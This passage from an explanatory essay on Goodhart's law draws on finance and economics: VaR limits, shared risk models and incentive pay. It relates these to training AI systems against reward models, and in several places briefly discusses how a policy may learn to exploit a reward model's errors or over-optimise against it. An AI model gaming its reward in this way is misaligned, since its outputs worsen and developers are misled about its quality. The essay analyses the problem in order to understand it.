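If the trader splits the money between two independent positions of this kind, the chance of at least one loss is 1.8%. The VaR is then £495, although the trader is now much less likely to lose the full £1,000. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) gives a similar example in which a portfolio of 100 different bonds has a higher VaR than the same amount invested in a single bond. It also describes how a bank could use options to lower its reported VaR while reducing its expected profit and increasing its possible losses.

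This can happen without any intention to cheat. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) considers an investor who dislikes risk, bears all her own losses and must limit the probability that her final wealth falls below a set level. Because protection against the worst market conditions costs the most, and a huge loss counts the same as a moderate one towards the limit, her best strategy is to insure against moderate losses and leave the worst outcomes uninsured, up to the permitted probability.

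Suppose she has £100 and can buy claims that each pay £1 in only one state of the market. Each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her, so without a limit she divides her money in proportion to the states' probabilities. The VaR limit allows at most a 1% chance of ending with less than £90. Basak and Shapiro's proposed alternative limits the expected size of the losses instead. Here, the shortfall below £90 must cost no more than £1 to insure.

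| State of the market | Probability | Price of a £1 claim | Wealth, no limit | Wealth, VaR limit | Wealth, expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 72p | £111 | £107 | £105 |
| Poor | 19% | 24.7p | £77 | £90 | £90 |
| Worst | 1% | 3.3p | £30 | £29 | £60 |

To comply with the VaR limit, she spends more on the poor state, which leaves less for the other two states. The expected-loss limit also makes her buy protection in the worst state, because that limit depends on the size of the loss.

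Basak and Shapiro report that losses in the worst states are often two to ten times as large under a VaR limit as under an expected-loss limit. Most of the difference arises because the expected-loss limit reduces those losses. The VaR limit increased them by only 1% to 10% compared with having no limit. In the table, the VaR limit costs the investor about £1 in a state with a 1% probability and saves her £13 in a state with a 19% probability, a trade-off that a regulator might well accept.

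The VaR limit can also encourage gambling. When the market has fallen far enough to put the £90 in doubt, Basak and Shapiro's investor may put more of her money into shares than she would without a limit, in the hope of recovering. She never does this under the expected-loss limit. A trader who earns bonuses on gains but doesn't bear the losses would have much more reason than this cautious investor to look for positions like the first one.

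AI developers face the same choice between counting failures and weighing them by severity. If a reward subtracts one point for any answer that contains an error, a dangerous dose receives the same penalty as a misspelt name.

### When many people use the same measure

Daníelsson argues, as a corollary to Goodhart's law, that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." A forecast of financial risk changes what traders do, and their trades move prices. In the Russian crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets more than doubled and many institutions breached their risk limits. They had similar models and limits, so they sold similar assets at the same time, which made prices fall further. Basak and Shapiro find the same effect in their model of a whole market, where investors with VaR limits make share prices more volatile in downturns and less volatile in upturns.

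The correlations that risk models depend on can also change in a crisis. Daníelsson cites monthly figures in which US and German markets had a correlation of 0.09 when both were rising and 0.52 when both were falling. Splitting the data this way changes the correlation by itself, but the two figures would still be about the same if returns were jointly normal with averages near zero. A bank that estimated one correlation from all the data would expect more protection from diversification than it would get in a crash.

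The corollary is too strong as a general law. Daníelsson himself notes that regulation played no direct part in the 1987 crash, when many investors used the same automatic hedging strategy. Common use of a strategy can therefore be enough to cause the problem. He also tested standard forecasting models and found that, with the most common type, losses exceeded the 99% VaR between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as they should. Errors like these don't require feedback from regulation, because a model can forecast badly without influencing anyone. He accepts that banks can use risk models internally, where skilled staff can fit a model to a particular purpose.

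In finance, this feedback usually needs many institutions acting together, as in the gilt sales of 2022. A single AI developer can produce it, because training one policy is enough to change the outputs that the reward model scores.

### Paying people by a measure

Employers have long used proxies to reward people, who can choose how to respond. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus may make a teacher work harder, but it also draws her attention away from what the tests leave out.

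Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it between the two. Even a small bonus for finishing on time would make it more profitable for him to put all his effort into that, so the homeowner should pay only a fixed wage.

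The opposite can be true when one task makes another easier. If the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, and wants some effort on both, then

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the first and second tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which effort on the second task raises the cost of doing more of it. Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1. If teaching basic skills leaves a teacher with less energy for the rest of her teaching, so that C₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If it makes the rest of her teaching easier, so that C₁₂ is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5. An unmeasured task is therefore a reason for weaker incentives only when it competes with the measured one.

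*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that paying people by something other than the employer's goal generally gives less than the best possible result, even if they don't mind risk. Uncertainty about pay isn't the main difficulty here. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by how risky it is and how much it distorts effort. The distortion is the angle between the vector d, which lists how much effort on each task contributes to the goal, and the vector y, which lists how much that effort raises the measure. Proxy rewards have a similar geometry.

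We can work out what this angle costs in a simple case. Suppose the cost of effort on each task is half the square of that effort, and the employee doesn't mind risk. With a bonus of b per point, she puts effort b × y into each task, using that task's value of y. The surplus, which is the value of her work minus the cost of her effort, is

surplus = b × (d · y) − b² × |y|² / 2

where d · y multiplies the two arrows' values task by task and adds the results, and |y| is the length of y. The surplus is largest at b = (d · y) / |y|², where it equals cos²(angle) times the largest surplus that any pay scheme could produce. If basic skills and curiosity matter equally but the test covers only basic skills, the angle is 45 degrees, so the best bonus achieves half of what was possible.

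This has the same form as the hedging formula, because a correlation is also the cosine of an angle. A hedge with a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, and a performance measure with a cosine of 0.9 achieves 81% of the possible surplus. Doubling the best hedge leaves as much risk as no hedge, and doubling the best bonus likewise reduces the surplus to zero.

But optimising too hard against a reward model can make the outputs themselves worse, a kind of damage that this pay model leaves out. As long as the angle is less than 90 degrees, a bigger bonus always makes the employee's work more valuable, and the surplus falls only because her extra effort costs more than it is worth.

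Employers can also choose whom to hire. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that when a company can measure profits better than social impact, the best manager may be someone biased towards impact. The company can then offer strong incentives for profit without distorting how the manager divides resources between the two. The nearest equivalent for a language model might be to start training on human approval from a reference policy that is unusually careful about facts.

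### When people can change the inputs

Index insurance works partly because farmers can't change the rainfall, but people can change many of the inputs to a statistical model. A lender might use honest data to fit a formula that predicts default, and later applicants might then adjust their finances to suit the formula. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study this problem when the training data are clean and the cost of later manipulation is known.

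If the effort needed to change an input rises with the square of the change, applicants change each input in proportion to its weight in the formula. Doubling a weight then doubles the manipulation and quadruples the resulting error in the score, so the total error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting such formulas, penalises this sum to keep the weights small. If manipulation is instead easy up to some point and then extremely hard, every applicant changes each input by about the same amount. The error is then proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which Lasso, another standard method, penalises.

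For some other kinds of manipulation cost, Hennessy and Goodhart propose testing each candidate formula on the data applicants would submit if that formula were used. A formula that predicts slightly less well on honest data may do better on this test because it gives applicants less reason to manipulate their data. The equivalent for a reward model would be to test it on the outputs of a policy trained against it. However, the method requires knowing what manipulation costs. A lender may be able to estimate how hard it is to inflate a reported income, but developers seldom know in advance how easily a policy will learn to exploit each of a reward model's errors.
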